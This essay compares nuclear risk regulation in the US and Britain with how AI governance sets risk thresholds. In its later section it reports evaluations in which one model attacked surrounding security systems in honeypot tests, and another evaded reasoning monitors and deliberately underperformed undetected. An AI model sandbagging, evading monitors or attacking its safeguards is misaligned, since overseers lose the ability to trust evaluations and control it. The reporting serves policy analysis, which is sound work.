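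Guidance also gives the public less protection than a regulation. To change a number in a regulation, the NRC normally has to propose the change, take comments and explain its decision. Under section 53.220, officials can accept a looser objective for a particular plant if they consider it appropriate. They may have good reasons, but a neighbor who wants to challenge the decision can't cite a number in the rule.

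### Litigation, false precision and poor fit

Several opponents thought a calculated risk was the wrong kind of quantity for this rule. Part 53 is supposed to be performance-based, meaning the regulator specifies results and the owner chooses how to achieve them. Stein's *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* (2022) opposed using the health objectives to measure performance, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* took the same view two years later. Other commenters said that performance suggests something measurable, while an accident frequency from a PRA is an estimate. The NRC answered that its definition of performance-based regulation has long included calculated results.

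The NRC's answer is right as a matter of definition, but it does not make the estimates easier to check. Romney Duffey, another commenter, thought nobody could verify the rule's frequency categories for events outside human experience. The final rule still has this problem, because an applicant's own metric usually depends on the same kind of estimate.

The industry mainly objected that one number would suit some reactors badly. The Nuclear Energy Institute and the United States Nuclear Industry Council wanted to put metrics in guidance instead of the rule. One of them expected some water-cooled plants to keep using CDF and LERF, and very small reactors to rely on a dose limit for a worst-case event. It said that several microreactors are not expected to have any credible accident that would give someone off the site more than 100 rem, which an earlier NRC study had used as the threshold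 for early death. Calculating a tiny risk of early death for such a plant would be wasted effort. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wanted to keep a comprehensive metric in the rule but let applicants use qualitative as well as quantitative methods.

The NRC partly agreed. The final rule lets applicants use other systematic risk evaluations instead of a PRA, or combine the two. But the NRC refused to move the metric entirely into guidance, because that would remove a foundation of the framework.

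A rule could draw lawsuits with or without a numerical objective. A binding objective would invite disputes about the PRA, as Meserve had feared, and an applicant could use Caputo's argument about cost to challenge the objective itself. A vague standard could instead be challenged as "arbitrary and capricious", the phrase American courts use when they overturn an agency's decision for lack of good reasons. The commenter who complained of unequal treatment used that phrase to describe the approach.

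Part 53 does contain one prominent number, the 25 rem over two hours that Section 53.210 uses as a reference dose for design-basis accidents. Some commenters wanted to lower it to 10 or 5 rem, and others wanted to attach a frequency to it. The NRC kept 25 rem and explained that it is a tool for designing safety features, not an acceptable dose for the public. So the agency can put a number in a regulation while saying that the number doesn't define safety. It could have treated the health objectives the same way, although calculating total risk requires far more assumptions than calculating the dose from one specified accident.

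The NRC dropped another number from the rule. The proposed version would have required owners to get NRC approval for any plant change that reduced certain safety margins by 25%. Duffey warned that a fixed threshold could discourage designers from claiming or building in extra margin. The NRC agreed that the threshold might cause problems in practice and said the matter was better handled in guidance.

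The better compromise would be to write the health objectives into the rule as a default. An applicant who met them by a sound method would satisfy the requirement for a comprehensive metric, and one who wanted to use another metric would have to show that it was at least as protective. A microreactor developer could do that with a simple worst-case dose calculation. Either way, the applicant would still have to meet all the other requirements for a license, including defense in depth. The NRC already treats the objectives as acceptable, so a default would mainly add a public standard for judging the alternatives.

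### Removing a qualitative duty

While the Commission was declining to add a numerical risk objective to its rules, it was also moving away from the qualitative duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Licensees have this duty even when doses are below the yearly limits in Part 20 of the NRC's rules, which are 0.1 rem for members of the public and 5 rem for most workers.

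Both frameworks in the staff's 2023 draft of Part 53 included ALARA requirements for plant design. The Commission rejected those too in March 2024, though it kept design objectives for routine releases. The final rule mostly refers to Part 20 for doses from normal operation, so a change to Part 20 would also affect plants licensed under Part 53.

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, went further and directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. This model assumes that each additional rem adds the same cancer risk, however small the total dose. The order claimed that the model lacked a sound scientific basis and led the NRC to demand protection against doses below natural background radiation.

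In July 2026 the NRC proposed to end ALARA. But it kept the linear model and declined to adopt a threshold below which it would consider doses categorically safe, so it cannot justify the change by claiming that doses below the limits are harmless.

Suppose a worker receives 4 rem a year, and shielding that costs $1,000 a year would cut this to 1 rem. At the NRC's risk figure of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ per rem, each year with the shielding lowers the worker's chance of dying of cancer by about 1 in 600. The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, so the reduction is worth $15,600 a year. ALARA requires the shielding. If the NRC ends ALARA and leaves the dose limit at 5 rem, the employer can omit the shielding, even though it is worth 15 times its cost by the agency's own figures.

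Supporters of the change reasonably complain that, under an open-ended duty, a licensee that has met every limit can never be sure that an inspector will not ask for a little more. The engineers who met at Palo Alto in 1981 made the same objection. The linear model can encourage such demands because it includes no dose at which further reductions become pointless. Duffey argued in his comments on Part 53 that without a threshold the goal must be zero release, which no real plant could achieve.

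But ALARA requires only what is reasonable, and the NRC could define "reasonable" for all doses by setting a price per person-rem averted, as it already does for routine emissions. At the 2022 price, no licensee would have to spend more than $5,200 to avert one person-rem. That would address the complaint about endless demands and keep the duty to make cheap improvements. The NRC would still need judgment for improvements that are hard to price, such as planning a job so that workers spend less time near a source.

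The ALARA duty still binds licensees until the NRC issues a final rule ending it. Part 53 may soon change as well. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would amend it and seven other parts of the regulations. The Breakthrough Institute reports that the agency has also proposed letting applicants rely directly on reactor authorizations from the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Part 53 applicants cannot rely directly on the NRC's own approvals under Parts 50 and 52, although they can reuse the technical information.

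The executive order also told the NRC to reduce the ACRS to the minimum required by law and to limit the committee's licensing reviews to truly novel or noteworthy issues. A change to the committee's role is due in November 2026. A new risk metric should count as novel, but later applicants may copy it without the same scrutiny. The committee examined the NRC's numbers for more than 40 years and often found faults in them. Now that each applicant can propose its own numbers, the NRC will need such independent review more than it did when every plant used the same benchmarks.

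## How does Britain combine numerical targets with a legal duty?

The NRC has proposed to end the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". British nuclear safety law is based on a similar duty, which covers accidents as well as routine doses. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect workers and the public from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The industry usually calls this reducing risks to ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects British nuclear sites, also has numerical targets, but its inspectors use them mainly to decide where to spend their time.

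### Gross disproportion

The usual meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the side of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, of removing it. An employer must take a precaution even if the sacrifice is somewhat greater than the benefit, and may omit it only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk averted.

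ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors, simplifies the test to two questions: what more could the owner do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't the owner do it? Whether the owner can afford the measure is irrelevant. The duty covers only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within the owner's control, but the owner has to keep looking for improvements as knowledge and circumstances change.

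The owner sets out its answers in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the site is safe. Every nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case. ONR judges the safety case and enforces the duty, though in a dispute a court may make the final decision on what was reasonably practicable.

### Good practice comes first

Most of these decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors first check whether the owner has followed relevant good practice, meaning the measures that normally reduce a risk of that kind enough to satisfy the law. Codes of practice formally approved by a regulator carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards, and then an industry's unwritten practices. Good practice only has to be good enough, and ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally ask for the best practice found anywhere.

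If an established standard calls for two independent cooling pumps, ONR would not usually accept an owner's calculation that the second pump costs too much for the risk it removes. The owner would have to show that another arrangement protects people at least as well. Owners may propose alternatives because good practice has no legal force of its own. For a novel design, good practice is only a starting point.

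Owners must also compare old plants with modern good practice, although rebuilding them to a new standard is often not reasonably practicable. An owner may argue that a plant is too close to retirement to be worth improving. ONR may accept this if the closing date is irrevocable and, typically, no more than ten years away. That condition avoids the problem that license renewal causes in the American cost-benefit method.

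### Three regions of risk

The Edwards test applies to one measure at a time and sets no limit on total risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, recommended that the government's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidance on how much nuclear risk people should have to tolerate. HSE did so in 1988 and later extended its framework to other industries.

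The framework sorts risks into three regions. A risk is unacceptable if it is too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) put this boundary at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Below 1 in a million a year, a risk is broadly acceptable, comparable to the risks most people run in daily life. Between these limits, society may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits if the owner has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

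ONR turned these regions into nine numerical targets in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the edition in use. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, which marks the bottom of the unacceptable region, and a Basic Safety Objective, which marks the top of the broadly acceptable one. These are the main values for accidents that affect the public:

| What the target measures | Basic Safety Level, per year | Basic Safety Objective, per year |
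|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Frequency of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Frequency of accidents at one facility that could give someone off the site more than 100 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Frequency of accidents at one facility that could give someone off the site 1 to 10 rem | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

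The same values appear in the draft of the next edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The accompanying consultation paper (ONR, 2026) lists the numbers ONR wants to change, which are all radiation doses rather than accident frequencies.

The last two rows come from a series of dose bands in which worse accidents have to be rarer, as in Farmer's 1967 criterion. Each band covers the total frequency of all such accidents at the facility, so an owner gains nothing by splitting one accident into ten versions. An applicant can gain from doing this under the American frequency-consequence target.

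### The force of each number

Two of the Basic Safety Levels are also legal limits on yearly dose, 2 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. The other levels do not bind owners. ONR's predecessor called the levels Basic Safety *Limits* until 2006. That year, according to Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, it renamed them and made every criterion except the legal limits a target. In the 2026 draft, ONR states that its risk framework "has no legal status".

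A plant whose risk is above the Basic Safety Level can therefore comply with the Act, if its owner has already done everything reasonably practicable. A plant whose risk is below the Basic Safety Objective can still break the Act if its owner has left out a cheap and useful improvement.

If a plant's risk is above the Basic Safety Level, inspectors give it priority and expect urgent action. The owner may keep running it only if no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, and inspectors will want a clear plan for reducing the risk. Otherwise ONR considers shutting it down. If the risk is between the Basic Safety Level and the Basic Safety Objective, inspectors decide how much attention to give the plant based on the size of the risk and the quality of the safety case, and they press for any further measure that looks reasonably practicable. If the risk is below the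 Basic Safety Objective, they check that the estimate is credible and do not usually ask for more, although the owner's legal duty still applies.

In the draft, ONR tells inspectors that an owner cannot justify a short period of high risk just by averaging the risk over the year, or just by arguing that the period is short. NRC officials used both arguments to defend seven weeks of extra operation at Davis-Besse. But like the NRC, ONR keeps sabotage out of the numbers, for much the same reason.

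### One decision, with a disproportion factor

An earlier section considered an upgrade that would lower a plant's CDF by 1 in 100,000 per year for its remaining 20 years. The health and property benefits together were about $2.3 million. If the upgrade cost $10 million, or 4.3 times its benefit, the NRC could not justify requiring it as an improvement beyond adequate protection.

In Britain the answer depends on how large a disproportion counts as "gross", and no statute or court has given a figure. At the Sizewell B inquiry, the former HSE head John Locke suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two if the risk is low and about ten if it is higher. With a factor of two, the owner must pay up to $4.6 million for this upgrade and can refuse to spend $10 million. A factor of ten raises the limit to $23 million, so the owner must install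 the upgrade.

Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, describes the practice as a factor of ten at the Basic Safety Level and one at the Basic Safety Objective, which leaves the factor between them open. Suppose the most exposed neighbor's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, halfway between the two values on a logarithmic scale. The factor could be 5.5, the ordinary average of one and ten, which would require the owner to buy the upgrade, or 3.2, the halfway point on a logarithmic scale, which would not. The sensible principle that owners should spend more where people are in more danger therefore doesn't produce one right answer. So ONR treats such calculations as support for an engineering argument and will not accept a calculation on its own.

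Good practice can matter more than the factor. The filtered vent that the NRC rejected in 2013 would have cost 12 times its benefit, so it would have failed the test even with a factor of ten. But much of Europe already had such filters. A British inspector could have argued that they were relevant good practice, and the owner would then have had to show that an alternative worked equally well. The NRC gave foreign practice much less weight in its analysis.

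### The complaint of endless cost

Critics say that a duty with no stopping point keeps adding cost. In 2025 the Prime Minister appointed a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. The taskforce published its report in November 2025, with 47 recommendations. Fingleton called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and saw regulation as central to the decline of the country's nuclear industry.

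One criticism concerned the Basic Safety Objective for routine public doses, which is 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year, or 0.002 rem. It comes from the linear model of radiation risk, under which 1,000 mSv adds a 5% chance of death, so 0.02 mSv adds 1 in a million. The average person in Britain receives about 130 times as much from all sources. Defenders answer that inspectors use the objective only to decide when to stop seeking further reductions. Fingleton replied that owners and inspectors treat it as something to achieve, as the word "objective" suggests.

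He also thought that good practice keeps getting stricter, because the features of the newest plant become the standard for the next one even if the risk has not changed. When Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for British approval, some inspectors objected to how high it would lift spent fuel, citing a 30-centimeter limit at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One proposed alternative needed a 230-meter ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had used a good deal of time and money.

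The same developer added expensive filters to the ventilation system, which cut the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. On the linear model, that lowers a person's yearly risk of death by 5 in a billion. If 1,000 people got the full benefit, the total benefit would be worth $45 a year at the $9 million that American agencies place on a statistical life, or $450 with a disproportion factor of ten. The existing law would almost certainly have excused the developer from fitting the filters. Fingleton's explanation is that companies expect an extra safety measure to take less effort than arguing with the regulator. If so, changing the disproportion factor would not have helped, but setting a level at which owners could confidently stop adding safety measures might have.

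Companies that do argue with regulators can succeed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one program by persuading regulators to accept more modest earthquake protection. It is hard to tell from such cases how much of Britain's high cost comes from the duty itself. Outsiders also cannot check the case studies, because Fingleton did not directly cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people would speak openly.

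The taskforce wanted the government, not ONR, to define which risks are tolerable. Regulators would then treat any risk in the broadly acceptable region as ALARP unless they had strong and compelling reasons not to. The taskforce also wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate" with a plain test of what is proportionate. Lord Mance called the older phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute in a Supreme Court judgment, which gives the change some support in case law, though lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. The Act covers every employer, and Nail (2025) pointed out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the recommendation matters well beyond the nuclear industry.

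### What the duty is good for

The best argument for the duty is that it covers hazards that no rule addresses. At Davis-Besse, the NRC staff ended up asking whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until February. Under the British duty, the owner would have had to explain why inspecting the nozzles sooner was not reasonably practicable. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, which knows the plant best and profits from running it, although the duty would not have revealed the corrosion in advance.

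The tilt toward safety also makes some allowance for bad estimates. If a risk assessment omits accidents and the true risk is three times the calculated one, a factor of three in favor of safety roughly corrects the error. This matters for severe accidents, where such omissions are common. The possibility of bad estimates is a poor reason to spend heavily on reducing tiny routine doses, because owners can estimate normal emissions much more reliably than the frequency of a meltdown. The taskforce's most convincing examples concern routine doses and good practice, and Fingleton accepted that some of the other targets reflect the potential for great harm to society. A reform could relax the treatment of routine doses and keep gross disproportion for major accidents.

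### The changes of 2026

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but it was more cautious about this recommendation. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), ministers promised to keep gross disproportion but define it in legislation, and to maintain the level of protection. They aimed to finish by the end of the year. They also promised that an independent panel would clarify what the three regions mean for nuclear sites and report by June. They ruled out changes to the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's framework.

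Ministers have also promised to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions, which may matter more in the long run. ONR's present guide tells inspectors that ONR has no authority to weigh such things as "keeping the lights on". The Edwards test compares the risk that a measure would remove with the sacrifice of adopting it, and counts the value of the electricity only as the owner's lost profit. If ONR can also count the public benefit of a new reactor, it will have a reason to accept risks that it would now ask the owner to reduce.

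In June, ONR issued new guidance intended to make safety cases practical tools for the people running a plant (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). Its draft principles followed on July 27. The draft renames "numerical targets" as "risk indicators". It also renames the Basic Safety Objective as the "regulatory focus level", to make clear that it is not a goal for owners. Inspectors should not seek further improvement when the risk is below that level.

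The draft would also raise the lower value for routine public doses from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. Under the linear model, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, which the draft leaves at 1 in a million. ONR justifies the new figure by the doses found around nuclear sites and how accurately people can measure them. That is a reasonable way to set the dose below which inspectors should stop scrutinizing, but ONR can no longer claim that the number follows from HSE's definition of acceptable risk.

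ONR expects to publish the final edition in December. The expert panel's findings were due in June, but ONR had not received them by late July. It intends to revise the risk framework again once they arrive. In September, the Centre for British Progress counted only 10 of the 47 recommendations as complete, according to UA.News' *UK plans to update nuclear rules by 2027*.

### Compared with the NRC

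In Britain the owner must keep reducing risk until it can justify stopping. In the United States, once a plant complies with the regulations, the NRC must justify asking for more, except under the ALARA duty. The American arrangement is more predictable for owners. The British one depends less on the regulator noticing a problem first, but it works only if owners are willing to say when they have done enough, and the taskforce found that many are unwilling to say so.

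The two countries also consider cost at different points. The NRC considers it only for improvements beyond adequate protection, where it weighs costs and benefits evenly and requires a substantial benefit. In Britain, cost is part of the basic duty at every level of risk, but the balance favors safety, and a small improvement can still be required if it is cheap. American law therefore gives the public a minimum level of protection regardless of cost. In Britain, apart from fixed requirements such as the dose limits, the nearest equivalent is the Basic Safety Level, which an owner may exceed for a while if nothing practicable can be done.

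Unlike the NRC, Britain has a separate numerical target for accidents that kill many people. Suppose an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year would cause 1,000 eventual cancer deaths, spread evenly over 5 million people. Each person's added risk would be 2 in a billion a year, a thousandth of the NRC's cancer objective. But the accident's frequency would equal the British Basic Safety Level for 100 or more deaths and be 100 times the lower British value. The British target also applies to the combined risk from everything on the site, whereas American analysts have traditionally assessed each reactor separately.

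This target has weaknesses. An accident that kills 100 people counts the same as one that kills 10,000. The death count may also depend on adding up very small doses across a large population, which the International Commission on Radiological Protection cautions against, according to Fingleton. The target also leaves out abandoned land. ONR addresses that through a qualitative principle in the draft, which says owners should show they have "practically eliminated" large releases. These are releases that would require protective measures off the site without limit in time or area. Unlike the large-release guideline that the NRC staff could not make work, ONR's principle defines a large release by the harm to the surrounding region and sets no frequency. Inspectors therefore still have to judge when a release is unlikely enough.

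## What numbers and what qualitative standards does AI governance use now?

Regulators use computing power and revenue to decide who must comply with rules on advanced AI, and deaths and dollar losses to define a catastrophe. Developers use test scores to help decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. But unlike Britain's nuclear targets, the EU's code of practice, California's law and OpenAI's published frameworks do not set a tolerated probability of harm. They use words such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently" instead, and the developer normally judges whether its own model meets the standard.

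### Computing power, money and deaths

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and the count includes operations used in later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California law adds duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

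These figures are easy to check but are crude measures of danger. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In their introductory statement, they warned that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years and asked the European Commission to explore thresholds based on what models can do.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to about $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the California and EU rules, uses similar figures for deaths and damage but does not count injuries. OpenAI's definition can also include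 incidents below these figures.

These definitions cover only the size of the harm, whereas Farmer's 1967 criterion for reactors also covered its frequency. If one developer puts the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, each has to decide whether its own risk is "material". An early version of New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers narrower. In ordinary English, "probable" would exclude nearly every catastrophe these laws address, though lawyers also use the phrase for consequences that a careful person would foresee.

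### Acceptable risk, as the developer defines it

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, using either numbers or labels such as "moderate". It must then define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin because, for example, tests may understate the model's abilities. The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

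The code requires a developer to justify its risk threshold, but contains no figure against which an official could check the justification. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes the requirement as a duty to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, which makes the code sound stricter than it is. For example, a developer could set its threshold at a model that breaks into eight of ten test programs. That is measurable, but an official could not tell from the score how many real attacks would follow, or how many would be too many.

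The EU's AI Office receives each developer's unredacted framework. It also receives a report on each model, with the reasons for accepting the model's risks and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This could be a serious outside check if the office has enough experts to read the reports. The drafting chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

California requires less. Large developers must publish a framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain risk assessments, according to a digest of the bill on CalMatters. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a developer that commits to little in its framework has little it can be fined for.

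Many AI companies say little about how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, bases its framework on capability levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm".

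The criteria came from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the scorers, so the totals partly measure agreement with his views. The finding about tolerance depends less on the scoring, because a reader can look for a stated probability.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model as one that could open unprecedented new ones. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is released, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

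In cybersecurity, a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Neither test includes the probability that anyone will be harmed.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026 that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript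 in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

OpenAI describes such decisions as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, and no single score decided this rating. It treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to make the model do more.

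The company also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many requests got past Astra's refusals. This is a real improvement, but the probability of harm also depends on how many people try, how often, and whether the company's monitoring stops them.

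OpenAI also ran "honeypot" tests, which gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests. With 100 tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

Some of the evidence pointed the other way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on September 3, Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. This barely weakens the Critical rating, since underperforming would only make a model look less capable. It matters more for the judgment on safeguards, which relies partly on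 those monitors and on the model behaving in tests as it would in use.

OpenAI itself made both the rating and the finding on safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews whether safeguards are sufficient, consists of the company's safety leaders. In August the company had said it would ask government agencies and independent organizations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But when it announced the rating and the finding, it named no outside body that had confirmed either.

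The standard is also changing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

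### Anthropic's "very low"

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. Its argument resembles a British safety case. The company's *Risk Report* of February 2026 divides the case on sabotage into separate claims, including one about what to expect given earlier models and the incentives in training, and another about the results of alignment tests.

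In June Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models (*System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5, 2026). In July it gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating, largely by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties.

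A comparison like this saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier rating. The label is also so broad that it can stay the same when the risk changes a lot. If "very low" meant any probability below 1 in 1,000, it would cover a fiftyfold rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the risk is higher than for models released before one called Mythos Preview, but "higher" could mean by 10% or by a factor of 50.

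Outside critics can question the evidence Anthropic publishes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the "very low" verdict on that model was stated with more confidence than the methods justified, because some reassuring conclusions depended on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. The essay does not claim that the model is unsafe. The blogger made a related objection about a research test in which Opus 5 wasted hours of a 24-hour run. He thought a competent user would have got better work out of the model. If so, the test understated what it can do.

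### Proposals for a tolerated risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, proposed that developers state how much risk would be too much. Developers would use this risk threshold to inform their decisions and to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

Suppose a developer will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that its model enables a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage. If 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 20,000. The developer then has to set a capability threshold, the test score at which a model would give that much help. No practical experiment could detect such a small change directly, so the threshold would depend on a chain of assumptions. It would be a proxy for the risk, much as the NRC uses core damage frequency as a proxy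 for its health objectives.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (June 2025) discussed sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with set precautions for each tier. Its argument for tiers is that defining unacceptable risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Under such a scheme, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths would fall in the same tier as the certainty of 100 deaths. Treating the first as worse would require an extra weight for large accidents, like the exponent the ACRS proposed in 1980.

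Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have made recommendations on intolerable risk. Work in this area draws on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit some risks instead of managing them. A prohibition doesn't require a tolerated probability, but someone still has to decide what evidence shows that a model poses a prohibited risk, the same problem OpenAI faced with Astra.

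### Estimating the risk

A tolerated probability is of little use unless someone can estimate the actual probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies the nuclear method to suit AI. An engineer can break a power system into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these. The model may also fail in new ways, as a control system could if it rewrote its own logic.

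Their assessors therefore begin by systematically listing a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting and the areas it could affect. They trace paths from these to harm, and also work backward from the harm. They place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Officials would then weigh the report card with other evidence and with acceptance criteria from elsewhere.

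The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they allow a wide range of expected harm. If a risk has a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 0.1 and 10. A limit of one expected death falls within that range, so the estimate could not show whether the system met it.

More detailed methods exist as proposals. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. In one, analysts describe scenarios and estimate their likelihood and damage. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each step's probability depends on earlier steps. Analysts can update the network as test results and incidents come in, but experts must supply many of the probabilities, and it is hard to get well-calibrated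 estimates from them.

Experts' estimates of the harm an AI model would add can differ more than their estimates of how often attacks would succeed. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year attempt a certain attack, each succeeds 1% of the time without AI, and each success causes $5 million in damage. One expert thinks a new model would raise the success rate to 1.5%, adding $500,000 of expected damage a year. Another thinks it would raise the rate to 6%, adding $5 million. Their success rates differ by a factor of four, but their estimates of the added harm differ by a factor of ten, because the added harm depends on the difference between the success rates with and without AI, both of which are uncertain.

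Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risk, although the EU code requires developers to use "state-of-the-art" ones, and they count validation among the open questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found difficulties at every stage of risk management. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The paper also found that the safety practices AI companies are developing often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Better probability estimates alone would not make the two compatible.

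## Could AI regulators combine numbers and judgment in the same way?

The NRC's arrangement has seven parts that an AI regulator might copy: a public risk goal, surrogates, a risk model, deterministic rules, a decision guide, operating experience and independent reviewers. These parts support one another. For example, the Commission could keep its health objectives out of licensing because every plant already had to obey detailed rules. Regulators of advanced AI have early versions of some parts and lack others.

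### A goal for individual risk

The numerical goal is the easiest part of the NRC's approach to copy, because choosing one takes authority more than data. The NRC's goal worked because it compared an unfamiliar risk with familiar ones, and because the Commission had the power to settle the argument. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the EU and California have set no comparable figure for AI, and that the US standards agency NIST has not set one in its guidance on AI risk.

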